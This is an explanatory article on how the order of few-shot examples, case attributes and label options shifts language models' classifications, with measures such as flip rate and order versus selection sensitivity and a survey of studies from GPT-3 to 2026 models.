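# Primacy and Recency Effects in Few-Shot Prompting: How the Order of Examples, Attributes and Labels Changes a Language Model's Classifications

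## Few-shot prompts and the three orders inside them

A large language model is a program that computes, for any text, how probable each possible next word is. In few-shot prompting, the user gets the model to do a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt (the text that goes into the model), followed by a new case without its answer. The user takes the model's continuation as the answer. Many people use this method for classification, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. The answer depends on what the prompt contains, and often also on the order of that content. Researchers call it a primacy effect when items have more influence on the answer because they come early, and a recency effect when they have more influence because they come late.

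### From a prompt to a label

A short prompt for classifying film reviews could look like this:

> Label each review as Positive or Negative.
>
> Review: A warm, funny film. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Review: The plot goes nowhere. Sentiment: Negative
>
> Review: I would happily see it again. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Review: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: Negative
>
> Review: Lovely costumes, dull story. Sentiment:

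The instruction contains the label list, the set of answers the model may give. Four examples follow, each an input with its correct label, and the unfinished last line is the query. Without the four examples, the prompt would be zero-shot.

A language model classifies sentiment with its ordinary output, a probability for every word in its vocabulary as the continuation of "Sentiment:". The user looks only at the label words. Suppose "Negative" gets 0.48, "Positive" gets 0.32, and thousands of irrelevant words share the remaining 0.20. Rescaled to sum to one, the two label probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, so the prediction is Negative. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, classified texts this way with GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, do not change. If the prompt contains news items and topics instead of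 reviews and sentiment labels, the same weights classify news. This ability to do a task from examples in the prompt alone is called in-context learning.

Companies do not always expose these probabilities, so researchers sometimes have to work from the written reply. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) compared the probabilities of the answer letters in 41 models with downloadable weights, but had to rely on one-letter written answers from three closed models.

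Zhao and colleagues split a prompt into a format, a set of examples, and a permutation of those examples. The order matters because these models process text from left to right. The model's computation at "The plot goes nowhere" reflects the review before it but cannot reflect the two after it. Two orderings of the same four reviews therefore put the model in different internal states by the time it reaches the query. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, accuracy ranged from 54% to 93% across orderings of one set of examples.

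### What can move

Three parts of a prompt have an order that a user could change without changing the content.

The most obvious of the three orders is the order of the examples. The second is the order of attributes within a case. The film reviews have no separate attributes, but a loan application does, and "Age: 44. Income: 31,000. Late payments: 3. Years in job: 9." could just as well begin with the late payments. The third is the order of the labels, since "Positive or Negative" could become "Negative or Positive". Labels are often numbered or lettered. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, reversed a five-step scale so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative", renumbered the examples to match, and translated the answers back before comparing them. When a label moves on such a list, its number changes too, so either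 change could explain a different answer.

Four examples can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. If two are positive and two negative, swapping the two positive reviews or the two negative ones leaves the sequence of labels unchanged, so there are 24 / (2 × 2) = 6 label patterns, each covering four orderings. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) lists them as NNPP, NPNP, NPPN, PNNP, PNPN and PPNN. Comparing predictions between and within these patterns helps identify the cause of an order effect. If predictions differ between PPNN and NNPP but hardly among the four orderings inside each, the position of the labels is probably responsible. If they differ among the four orderings of PPNN, the positions of the individual reviews must matter.

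Testing every ordering quickly becomes impossible as the number of examples grows. Wang and colleagues compared four orderings of the 25 examples, five per class, that they used for their five-class tasks. Those examples have about 1.6 × 10²⁵ possible orderings and about 600 trillion label patterns. Lu and colleagues sampled at most 24 orderings when they used more than four examples. The gap between the best and worst ordering in such a sample can understate the gap among all orderings, but not overstate it.

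### Why order should usually not matter

Suppose someone draws the examples independently, all from the same task. An ideal reader of the prompt would start with some belief about which rule connects inputs to labels, and would update that belief on each example. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{rule} \mid e_1, \dots, e_n) \propto P(\text{rule}) \times P(e_1 \mid \text{rule}) \times \dots \times P(e_n \mid \text{rule}).$$

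The right-hand side is a product, so the order of its factors does not matter. If a rule gives four examples the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, their product is 0.18 in all 24 orderings. The ideal reader therefore ends with the same beliefs and makes the same prediction each time. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) argue in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* that, for a general class of tasks, the best possible predictor depends on which examples the prompt contains but not on their order. Statisticians call the underlying property exchangeability. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) defines a sequence as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint probability distribution.

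This sets a standard for a good predictor rather than describing how language models behave. The network that Wakayama and Suzuki analyse takes a plain average over the examples, so their order cannot affect its output, whereas it can affect the output of ordinary language models.

The argument is simpler for attributes, since reordering the columns doesn't change the applicant they describe. *TabXLLM* (2025), a paper on predicting from tables, writes this condition as f\*(T) = f\*(π(T)), where f\* gives the true label of a record T and π is any rearrangement of its columns. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) distinguishes word order within a sentence, which carries meaning, from orderings that should not affect the answer, such as the order of answer options or of facts in a long prompt.

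The argument's premise does not always hold. In a time series, the order is part of the data because yesterday's value helps predict today's. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) treats temporal order as the structure that carries the information. Wakayama and Suzuki make the same exception for any prompt whose examples depend on one another.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compares a task in which the order of trials carries no information with one in which it does. Its models predict a person's next choice in a psychology experiment from that person's earlier choices. In the first task, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the experimenters drew each trio independently. In the second, people chose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, and each answer determined the next offer. The researchers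 shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. For models fine-tuned on human choices, the probabilities barely changed on the odd-one-out task but clearly changed on the rewards task. Both results are appropriate, because sensitivity to order is a fault only when the order carries no information.

The order of rows and columns in a table can carry meaning, even though database theory treats it as insignificant. *Observatory* (2023), a study of how models represent tables, notes that people may sort rows by date and may put related columns next to each other. Some people arrange columns by importance. One table user interviewed for *Untidy Data* (2021) rearranged them often, explaining, "I need to see the most important information first". In a table like that, the first column hints at what its compiler thought mattered.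 Label lists can have a natural order too. A scale from "very negative" to "very positive" is harder to follow when scrambled, and "none of the above" makes sense only at the end.

A model trained on human text might reasonably treat position as a weak clue, since people often put typical or important items first in a list and nothing in the prompt shows that the examples were shuffled. That would justify a small shift in doubtful cases, but not a fall from 93% accuracy to little better than guessing.

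### Primacy and recency

The terms "primacy" and "recency" come from research on human memory. People who hear a list of unrelated words and then recall them in any order remember more from the beginning and the end than from the middle. *RECAPP-XPR*, a paper on a smartphone app for memory experiments, describes the resulting U-shaped curve. Psychologists extended the terms to judgement, where the classic case is Solomon Asch's 1946 experiment on the order of traits in a description of a person.

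In work on language models the words cover three different things, depending on what moves.

| What moves | Primacy effect | Recency effect |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Predictions lean towards the labels of the first examples | Predictions lean towards the labels of the last examples |
| Attributes of a case | The first attributes sway the judgement most | The last attributes sway the judgement most |
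| Label list | The model chooses options near the top too often | The model chooses options near the bottom too often |

An example comes with a label, which the model can repeat. An attribute only suggests a label, as three late payments suggest refusing a loan, so a researcher has to know which label each attribute suggests before looking for a primacy effect. In a label list, the item in the favoured position is itself the answer. A model may not favour the same position in all three cases. For example, it could favour the last example's label and the first-listed option in the same prompt.

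The effects are easy to confuse even in the small prompt above, because its last example is negative and "Negative" also comes last in the instruction. If a model answers Negative too often, the cause could be recency among the examples, recency in the label list, or a preference for the word itself. Separating these causes requires changing one order at a time. The labels also need to be balanced, because models tend to predict whichever label is most frequent among the examples, which Zhao and colleagues call majority label bias. Using two examples of each class prevents this bias from affecting the comparison.

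### Three ways to measure the effect

The oldest measure is the spread of accuracy across orderings. The researcher runs a whole test set under several orderings of one fixed set of examples, computes the accuracy for each, and reports the range or the standard deviation. *Order Matters* (2025) separates order sensitivity, the variation from permuting one set, from selection sensitivity, the variation from exchanging the set itself. To vary the set without also varying the order, the paper uses a default arrangement. For classification, it groups the examples by label and sorts everything alphabetically.

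Accuracy can stay the same even when many predictions change. Suppose a model classifies 70 of 100 cases correctly under one ordering, and another ordering makes 10 of those 70 wrong and 10 of the other 30 right. Accuracy is 70% both times and the spread is zero, yet 20 cases have changed label. The flip rate, the share of cases whose predicted label changes when only the order changes, is 20%. With two labels and 70% accuracy under both orderings, it could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. Accuracy cannot change by more than the flip rate, because a case that keeps its label stays right or stays wrong. Measuring the flip rate doesn't require correct labels, and it includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy.

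A flip is a change in the content a model chooses, not the symbol it outputs, so a model that always replies "A", whatever A stands for, has a flip rate of 100%. The flip rate also depends on the number of orderings tested, because more orderings give each case more chances to flip. On four-option questions, Ok and colleagues found an average flip rate of 38% across four rotations of the options and 47% across all 24 orderings. Flip rates from different designs are therefore not directly comparable.

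To find out which end of a list the model favours, researchers look at the distribution of chosen positions. They present every option equally often in every position and count where the answers land. Accuracy and the flip rate don't show this. If the change of order in the 100 cases is a swap of two labels, the 80 stable cases keep their label, so each lands once on the first position and once on the second. Each of the 20 flipping cases lands on the same position twice, because there are only two labels. If that is always the first position, it collects 80 + 40 = 120 of the 200 answers, or 60%, which is a primacy effect. If ten of the flipping cases stick to the first position and ten to the second, the answers are split evenly.

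Ok and colleagues proved a general version of this arithmetic. In a balanced design, the unevenness of the whole distribution, measured as a standard deviation, equals the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness among the flipping cases alone. Many flips with a mild lean can produce the same overall figure as a few flips with a strong one. In practice, the lean can shrink while the flip rate barely changes. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a Llama model had a flip rate of 54.7% when it answered multiple-choice questions directly and 53.3% when it reasoned first. Its tendency to favour particular letters, measured as the spread in accuracy across the letters that can hold the right answer, fell from 5.6 to 0.8.

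### The noise under a flip rate

The same prompt, sent twice, can return two different answers. One reason is that users can choose a "temperature" above zero, which makes the software draw each word at random according to its probability instead of always taking the most likely one. But Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial model services are not fully repeatable at temperature zero either. A flip rate therefore needs a noise level for comparison. The natural choice is the re-send rate, the share of predictions that change when the same prompt is sent again.

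Sometimes changing the order alters far more answers than repeating the same prompt does. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), an audit of demographic bias, a repeat run changed 0.52% of 1.19 million matched decisions, while swapping the order of the answer options flipped 38% to 73%. Ok and colleagues found much smaller differences when they tested three closed OpenAI models on a set of exam questions. Two calls to GPT-6.1 Sol disagreed on 1.7% of questions when the ordering was the same and on 1.6% when it differed. For GPT-6 Luna, the only one of the three models with a clear excess, the figures were 16.8% and 21.0%. Luna's flip rate over four orderings was 34%, but repetition alone might produce much of that, so it is fairer to compare two calls with the same ordering to two calls with different orderings.

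Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of check on ten models at temperature 0.7. Re-sending the same prompt changed 0% to 16% of predictions, and reversing the label scale changed significantly more in six of the ten models. They also tested all ten at temperature zero, found flips in every model, and attributed every flip to position because they assumed such runs are deterministic. That assumption is doubtful for models reached over the internet, and running each prompt twice would have tested it.

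Subtracting the re-send rate from the flip rate does not give the share of cases that order alone changed, because re-sending and reordering both mostly affect borderline cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that run-to-run variation matters most for words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly matters near 0 or 1. Ok and colleagues found that reordering mostly flips questions on which the two leading options are close. A borderline case that changes under a new ordering might therefore have changed anyway. Separating the two effects for a single case takes several calls under each ordering, enough to estimate how often each label comes up and whether that frequency shifts with the order.

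## Experiments that reorder a fixed set of examples

In 2021, two research groups each measured a model's accuracy under every ordering of four examples. The models they tested are long out of date, but later papers still cite their results as the main evidence that example order matters.

### Every ordering of four examples

Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four examples from SST-2, a standard collection of film review sentences labelled positive or negative. They ran all 24 orderings of each set on a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters. These runs produced the accuracy range mentioned earlier, 54.3% to 93.4%. Half of the test sentences were positive, so a model that gave every sentence the same label would have scored about 50%. Reordering the examples could affect accuracy at least as much as replacing them.

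Lu and colleagues tested all 24 orderings of one set of four example reviews, two positive and two negative, on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. With the best orderings, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 classified over 90% of test reviews correctly, about as well as models trained on more than 60,000 labelled reviews. With other orderings of the same four examples, models' accuracy fell to around 50%. Accuracy varies much less in conventional training, where its standard deviation across different random starting points is typically below one percentage point.

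A good ordering for one model was often a bad one for another. One ordering gave 88.7% accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% on the version half that size. Lu and colleagues also ranked the 24 orderings by accuracy for each model and computed rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.05 between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. None of the six label patterns was reliably good across models either.

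The correlation is weaker evidence than the fall from 88.7% to 51.6%. In a wider test by the same researchers, the largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% accuracy on film reviews, and its accuracy hardly varied. When all orderings score about the same, a few test cases determine their ranking, so that ranking would probably not match any other.

With most of the failing orderings, the model gave one label far more often than the other, which explains why the worst scores cluster near 50%. A bad ordering may therefore push all the answers toward one label without making the model worse at telling a good review from a bad one. Zhao and colleagues attribute this shift partly to recency.

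### Crossing example sets with orderings

Most research on few-shot prompts tries to find better examples, on the assumption that their order matters less. Warren Li and colleagues tested that assumption in *Order Matters*. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples, applied the same ten permutations to each set, and ran the resulting 100 prompts on the same 500 test cases.

A permutation here is a rule for reordering the examples, such as "put the fifth example first, then the second, then the eighth". It is applied to the paper's default order, which groups examples by label. There were always twice as many examples as classes. If every class had two, the first two places in the default order belonged to the same class in all ten sets. A permutation that moves the first example to the end then puts an example of that class last in every set. Each permutation therefore produces one fixed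 sequence of labels, and changing the set changes only the texts.

Write $a_{i,j}$ for the accuracy with set $i$ under permutation $j$, and SD for the standard deviation. The two measures are

$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathrm{SD}(a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,10}),$$

$$\text{selection sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathrm{SD}(a_{1,j},\dots,a_{10,j}).$$

Order sensitivity is the typical spread along a row of the grid, and selection sensitivity is the typical spread down a column. The ratio of selection sensitivity to order sensitivity is above 1 when the choice of examples matters more than their order.

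Li and colleagues tested 14 downloadable models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-5-nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Averaged over all results, order sensitivity was 1.97 percentage points and selection sensitivity was 2.25, so choosing different examples moved accuracy only 14% more than reordering the same ones. The mean ratio of selection sensitivity to order sensitivity was 1.09 on the five classification tasks and 1.46 on the two sets of maths problems.

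| Task | Order (points) | Selection (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News: news items, 4 topics | 2.73 | 2.75 | 1.01 |
| DBPedia: encyclopedia entries, 14 classes | 2.68 | 3.08 | 1.15 |
| MMLU: exam questions, 4 options | 1.72 | 2.06 | 1.20 |
| New York Times articles, 10 locations | 1.89 | 2.16 | 1.14 |
| New York Times articles, 9 topics | 2.29 | 2.23 | 0.97 |
| GSM8K: school maths | 1.39 | 2.20 | 1.58 |
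| MATH: competition maths | 1.68 | 2.23 | 1.33 |

GPT-5-nano had the lowest ratio of any model, 0.85, so order mattered more than selection for this model. The result depends heavily on the task. Across orderings, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.8 points on AG News and 6.1 on DBPedia, but only about 1 point on each of the other three classification tasks.

Li and colleagues' standard deviation of 1.97 points is much smaller than the 39-point gap between Zhao and colleagues' best and worst orderings, partly because the two figures measure different things. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of ten orderings beats the worst by about three standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 1.97 points corresponds to a gap of about 6 points. The 39-point gap is also an extreme case, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over many models and tasks and used prompts with 8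 to 28 examples.

### Is one ordering really better than another?

The measures of order and selection overlap, so a ratio near 1 isn't enough to show that the two are equally important. The accuracy in each cell of the grid depends on how good the set is in general, how good the permutation is in general, how well the two suit each other, and chance. The last two factors add to both the spread along rows and the spread down columns, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

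A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the standard deviation in general quality is 1.2 points across sets and 0.5 across permutations, while suitability and chance together contribute a standard deviation of 1.9. Variances add, so the spread is √(0.5² + 1.9²) = 1.96 points along a row and √(1.2² + 1.9²) = 2.25 down a column. The ratio is about 1.15, almost exactly what Li and colleagues found, even though the sets differ more than twice as much as the permutations do.

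If an ordering works well with a particular set of examples, that is a genuine order effect for somebody who has already chosen that set. Most order effects are probably of this kind, because a rule like "fifth first, then second" has no obvious reason to suit every set. It is a more serious problem if an ordering does well only by chance.

In another invented example, a model assigns one of two labels to each of 500 test cases. It gets 400 cases consistently right or consistently wrong, whatever the ordering. The other 100 are borderline, and under each ordering the model has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right. The number it gets right among these 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, or 1 percentage point of accuracy on the full test. Any two orderings disagree on about 50 cases, a flip rate of 10%, and the best of ten orderings will score about 3 points higher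 than the worst. These differences are due to chance, so no ordering is better in general and the ranking would change with 500 new test cases.

Even if all 500 cases were independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would be only 2.24 points. On AG News and DBPedia, the two tasks with the widest spread, order sensitivity exceeds this in 12 of 30 combinations of model and task. Independent changes cannot produce that much variation, which means that many cases must have changed together, as they do when an ordering pushes the whole test set towards one label. By contrast, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 had an order sensitivity of 0.55 points on DBPedia, and 30 borderline cases out of 500 would be enough to produce it.

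The 1.97-point average therefore combines a minority of large, real effects with many small ones that could be due to chance. Some differences carry over to new cases, since the orderings that Li and colleagues picked on separate development data usually beat the average on the test data. But they ran each prompt only once, so variation between identical runs may account for part of both measures, particularly for GPT-5-nano, which outsiders can reach only through OpenAI's service.

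### Larger models are usually steadier

Li and colleagues found that order sensitivity falls as models get larger in several model families. In the Qwen2.5 family it drops from 2.23 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.19 at 7 billion, and in Gemma-2 from 2.04 points at 2 billion to 1.15 at 9 billion. In the Llama 3 models, however, it falls from 1.84 points at 1 billion parameters to 1.52 at 3 billion, then rises to 2.77 at 8 billion.

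The Llama exception comes mainly from DBPedia, where the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across orderings. In a further test with 128 orderings, that model classified only 33% of the DBPedia entries correctly on average, while the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 78%. The larger model is unlikely to be so much worse at recognising what an encyclopedia entry is about, so it may have given many answers in the wrong form, more often after some orderings than after others. Gemma-3 has a similar outlier in MMLU, which raises its average order sensitivity from 0.95 points to 1.57.

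The older GPT-3 results suggest one reason why larger models are not less sensitive to order on every task. Lu and colleagues report the standard deviation of accuracy for each model and task, computed from runs with several example sets and orderings. On film reviews, it fell from 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter model to 0.6 for the 175-billion-parameter model. On classifying sentences as subjective or objective, it rose from 2.9 to 7.3. The smaller model averaged 49% on that task, which is what guessing would give, so a bad ordering could hardly lower its accuracy. The larger model averaged 71%. Accuracy cannot vary much when a model fails or succeeds under every ordering, so the largest effects should appear in between. A more capable model can therefore be more sensitive to order on a task it can only partly do.

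In *OptiSeq*, Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2025) also found that size alone did not remove the effect. They ran all six orderings of three examples on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and accuracy on text classification varied by about 17 points. Although this is a gap between orderings rather than a standard deviation, it is far larger than Li and colleagues' figures imply. The use of only three examples in *OptiSeq* probably contributed to the gap. The classification tasks had four, five and six classes, so every prompt left at least one class without an example, and a model that leans towards the labels it has just read would do badly on the missing classes. Li and colleagues used enough examples to show every class twice.

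Bhope and colleagues also observed that the best ordering differs from one test case to the next. One would expect the same from borderline cases, because any case that flips is right under some orderings and wrong under others. In hindsight, it has a "best" ordering even if the flips are random.

Some researchers have reported small effects of order. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) estimates how much each example in a prompt contributes to the result. Its method records which examples are present but not their order, so it works well only if order matters little. In tests on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with four examples per prompt, the standard deviation of the loss across orderings was about 11% of the mean loss.

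Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so it is 0 when that probability is 1. If the mean loss were 0.20, a standard deviation of 11% would be 0.022, and moving one standard deviation up or down would put a typical probability for the correct label at about 0.80 or 0.84. Such a shift changes the prediction only in cases that were already close. This is compatible with the results from accuracy grids, since a fair number of borderline labels can flip while the loss moves only a little. The loss result does not measure how many labels changed, and it covers one fairly small model.

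### More examples

The 2021 studies suggested that adding examples to a prompt would not eliminate order sensitivity. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy still varied widely with 16 examples, but they drew new examples each time, so the variation came from selection as well as order. Lu and colleagues isolated the effect of order by rearranging fixed sets of examples in prompts for the GPT-2 models. Adding examples raised accuracy, but the spread across orderings stayed large and sometimes grew. They concluded that order sensitivity was likely a fundamental problem of in-context learning, regardless of the number of examples.

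Averaging over shuffles can hide this variation. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) tested eight models of up to 13 billion parameters. They drew five sets of 20 examples, shuffled each set 20 times, and added the examples to the prompt one at a time, measuring accuracy after each addition. Averaged over the shuffles, accuracy rose for about the first eight examples and then levelled off, as earlier studies had found. In individual shuffles, accuracy kept jumping up and down through the 20th example.

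Only the end of each sequence isolates the effect of order, because all the shuffles then contain the same 20 examples. After five additions, two shuffles usually contain different sets of five, so a jump may come from the text of the latest example. Schoch and Ji do show that advice such as "use eight examples" describes an average over many prompts, whereas a user normally has just one.

Later models can read much longer prompts. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, gave models up to thousands of examples and found that these long prompts were less sensitive to random shuffling than short ones. Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, found a similar result with open models of up to about 8 billion parameters, which they used to detect advertisements for illegal goods and services. Order mattered most when the model had two labels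 and few examples, and only marginally when it had many examples.

One plausible reason is that random shuffles of a long list almost always mix the labels thoroughly. With two positive and two negative examples, the last two share a label in a third of all orderings. With 50 of each, the last ten share a label in about one shuffle in 840. A model that favours the most recent labels would therefore classify inputs very differently across orderings of the short list but almost identically across shuffles of the long one.

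If so, long prompts are stable when their examples are shuffled, but not in every arrangement. Bertsch and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they grouped the examples by label and accuracy fell. A random sample of shuffles would almost never include such an arrangement, but a user who copies examples from a spreadsheet sorted by category would produce it.

### Examples with worked solutions

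Prompts for reasoning tasks often contain examples that show the steps of a solution before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether order sensitivity also declines as the number of such examples grows. They measured the standard deviation of accuracy across five random orders of up to 128 examples. The standard deviation was low on ordinary classification tasks, as in the earlier work. On maths problems with worked solutions, it increased with the number of examples, both for a model that answers directly and for one that writes out its reasoning first.

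When the same researchers repeated the test with newly drawn examples, the trend became much less regular. The table gives the standard deviation across five orderings, in percentage points. For geometry, the longest prompts held 90 examples instead of 128.

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
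| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |

Only one of the four rows rises at every step. Five orderings are also too few to measure a standard deviation well. If the true value were 1 point and accuracies followed a bell curve, 95% of estimates from five orderings would fall between 0.35 and 1.67 points, a range that covers nearly all the figures in the first three rows. The repeat therefore doesn't confirm that the spread grows, but it does suggest that adding worked solutions doesn't reduce the spread the way adding examples does in classification.

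Llama's sensitivity to order seems to depend on which solutions are in the prompt. Chung and colleagues replaced the dataset's solutions with ones Llama had written, and kept only those that ended in a wrong answer. With 16 examples, average accuracy rose from 23.6% to 35.6%, and the standard deviation across orderings fell from 3.6 points to 0.7. The researchers think a model can follow its own way of reasoning more easily, even when it leads to a mistake.

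Their broader explanation is that the model learns a procedure from the solutions as it reads, much as a student works through a textbook, so an abrupt change of topic disrupts it. In one experiment, they kept all the geometry questions and answers but replaced every solution with the first example's. Qwen3-14B lost 2.5 points of accuracy with 128 examples and none with 16. This supports the claim that the model uses the solution steps when it has many of them, but it does not test whether their order matters.

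### Large models of 2026

No one appears to have published an experiment that tests many orderings of a fixed set of classification examples on the largest current models. Li and colleagues left out Claude and the full-size GPT-5 because of the cost. The closest evidence comes from somewhat older large models on tasks other than classification.

To test their textbook idea, Chung and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same worked maths examples in two different orders. They converted each example into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and treated each ordering as a path from one embedding to the next. Both orderings kept similar examples close together, but one path turned gently and the other sharply. On geometry with 16 examples, GPT-5.2 solved 80.4% of the problems after the gentle ordering and 72.7% after the sharp one. With 128 examples, the gap shrank to 75.1%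 versus 74.5%. On number theory, the gap was between 2 and 3 points at every prompt length. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers designed the sharp ordering to be bad, so the 7.7-point gap is little evidence of what an ordinary shuffle would do. It does show that example order could still affect a model of this class.

Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, reordered few-shot examples for two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Between 0% and 0.5% of answers flipped on school maths problems, compared with between 32% and 54% on programming tasks. The researchers attribute this difference to the fact that a maths problem has one correct answer, while many programs can solve the same coding task, so a change in the examples may lead the model to switch from one acceptable program to another.

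Classification items, like the maths problems, have a single correct answer, but some are doubtful cases, which school maths mostly lacks. Neither figure can therefore be used as an estimate for classification. The coding figure may also include a lot of noise. For other kinds of reordering, Paruchuri and colleagues ran a control in which they sent the identical prompt six times at temperature zero. On a set of medical questions, 11% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and 15% of Gemini 3 Flash's flipped with the order unchanged, compared with 20% and 21% when the order of the evidence passages changed. They did not run this control on the few-shot prompts. They gave the few-shot results only a short appendix, partly because they consider few-shot prompting "increasingly outside the deployment-default regime". That view may also help explain why nobody has run the larger experiment.

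A model that performs well on one task may still be sensitive to order on another. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tests prompts that ask a model to process many items together, rather than learn from solved examples. The researchers placed items with different labels at chosen positions and compared the model's accuracy across arrangements. The gap between the best and worst arrangements was at least 40 percentage points for every model, and about 90 for some. This gap was larger than the variation from replacing the items with others. It should also be larger than the gap from random shuffles, because the arrangements concentrated certain labels in certain places. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers to maths problems hardly changed when its examples were reordered, averaged 82% accuracy on these prompts but still had a gap of 40 points.

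## Experiments that control where each label appears among the examples

To test whether the first or last examples have more influence, researchers keep the number of examples per label fixed, change only the order of the labels, and count how often the model predicts each label on a balanced test set. If half the test reviews are positive, an unbiased model should predict Positive about half the time, whether the prompt lists two positive examples and then two negative ones (PPNN) or the reverse (NNPP). A recency effect produces too many Negative predictions after PPNN and too many Positive predictions after NNPP, and a primacy effect does the opposite.

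An experiment needs both sequences because a model may prefer one label word wherever it appears. Suppose the model predicts Negative for 70% of the test set after PPNN and for 40% after NNPP. Negative averages 55%, which is 5 points above an even split and measures the model's preference for that word. The label in last place gets 70% in one run and 60% in the other, an average of 65%, so being last adds 15 points. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reports an extreme preference for one label word in models that fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. When the labels were "circle" and "square" instead of "positive" and "negative", the models gave the same label for every query, even though both classes had equally many examples.

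### GPT-3 and the last label

Zhao and colleagues tested the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on film reviews, with four examples in each prompt. After two positive examples followed by two negative ones (PPNN), the model strongly preferred Negative. With unbalanced prompts, it usually favored the more common label (majority label bias), but recency could outweigh the majority. After PPPN, nearly 90% of predictions were Negative, although three of the four examples were positive. On a balanced test set, that limits accuracy to about 60%, because the model can get at most about 10 of every 50 positive reviews right.

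When a prompt has only one example, both biases favor the same label, because it is both the most frequent and the most recent. Zhao and colleagues found that adding one example to a prompt that had none often lowered accuracy, because the model kept repeating that example's class. On DBPedia, which has 14 classes, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 25.9%.

They also looked for recency in fact retrieval, where the model completes statements such as "Obama was born in". Each of the four examples has its own answer, which is sometimes also correct for the query, so they subtracted how often each example's answer was correct from how often the model gave it.

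| Position of the example | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives its answer (%) | 20.7 | 19.8 | 29.9 | 26.8 |
| Its answer is correct (%) | 12.2 | 11.5 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Excess (points) | 8.5 | 8.3 | 14.3 | 16.1 |

The model repeated the third answer most often, but that answer was also correct most often. After the subtraction, the fourth answer is the most over-predicted. The model gave it 2.5 times as often as it should have, compared with 1.7 times for the first. The model over-predicted all four answers, so it copied from the whole list, but more from the later half. These figures come from only three sets of examples, so the small difference between the third and fourth positions could be due to the particular answers in those positions.

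*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a more extreme case in base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The models had 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, and each prompt contained eight examples. When all eight had the label "cat", the models got almost no descriptions of dogs right. Including one "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% if it came last and made no difference if it came first. However, the test contained only descriptions of dogs, so a model that just copied the last label would also have scored 100%. The result is strong evidence of recency, but it doesn't show that the last example restored the model's ability to tell dogs from cats.

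### Why no label pattern suits every model

Lu and colleagues found no label pattern that was reliably good across models. This is compatible with the finding by Zhao and colleagues, who counted predictions, that models favour the last label. Lu and colleagues ranked patterns by accuracy, which also depends on each model's preference for a label word.

Two hypothetical models predict Positive when a score is above zero. In both models, a positive review adds 1 to the score and a negative review subtracts 1, while a recency effect adds 1 if the last example is positive and subtracts 1 if it is negative. The models differ only in a constant preference, which adds 1 to the score in model A and subtracts 1 in model B.

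| | After PPNN | After NNPP |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: preference plus recency | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Model A: accuracy | 100% | 50% |
| Model B: preference plus recency | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| Model B: accuracy | 50% | 100% |

The best pattern for A is the worst for B, even though recency works the same way in both. Real models also differ in the strength of their recency effect, so their rankings are even less likely to match.

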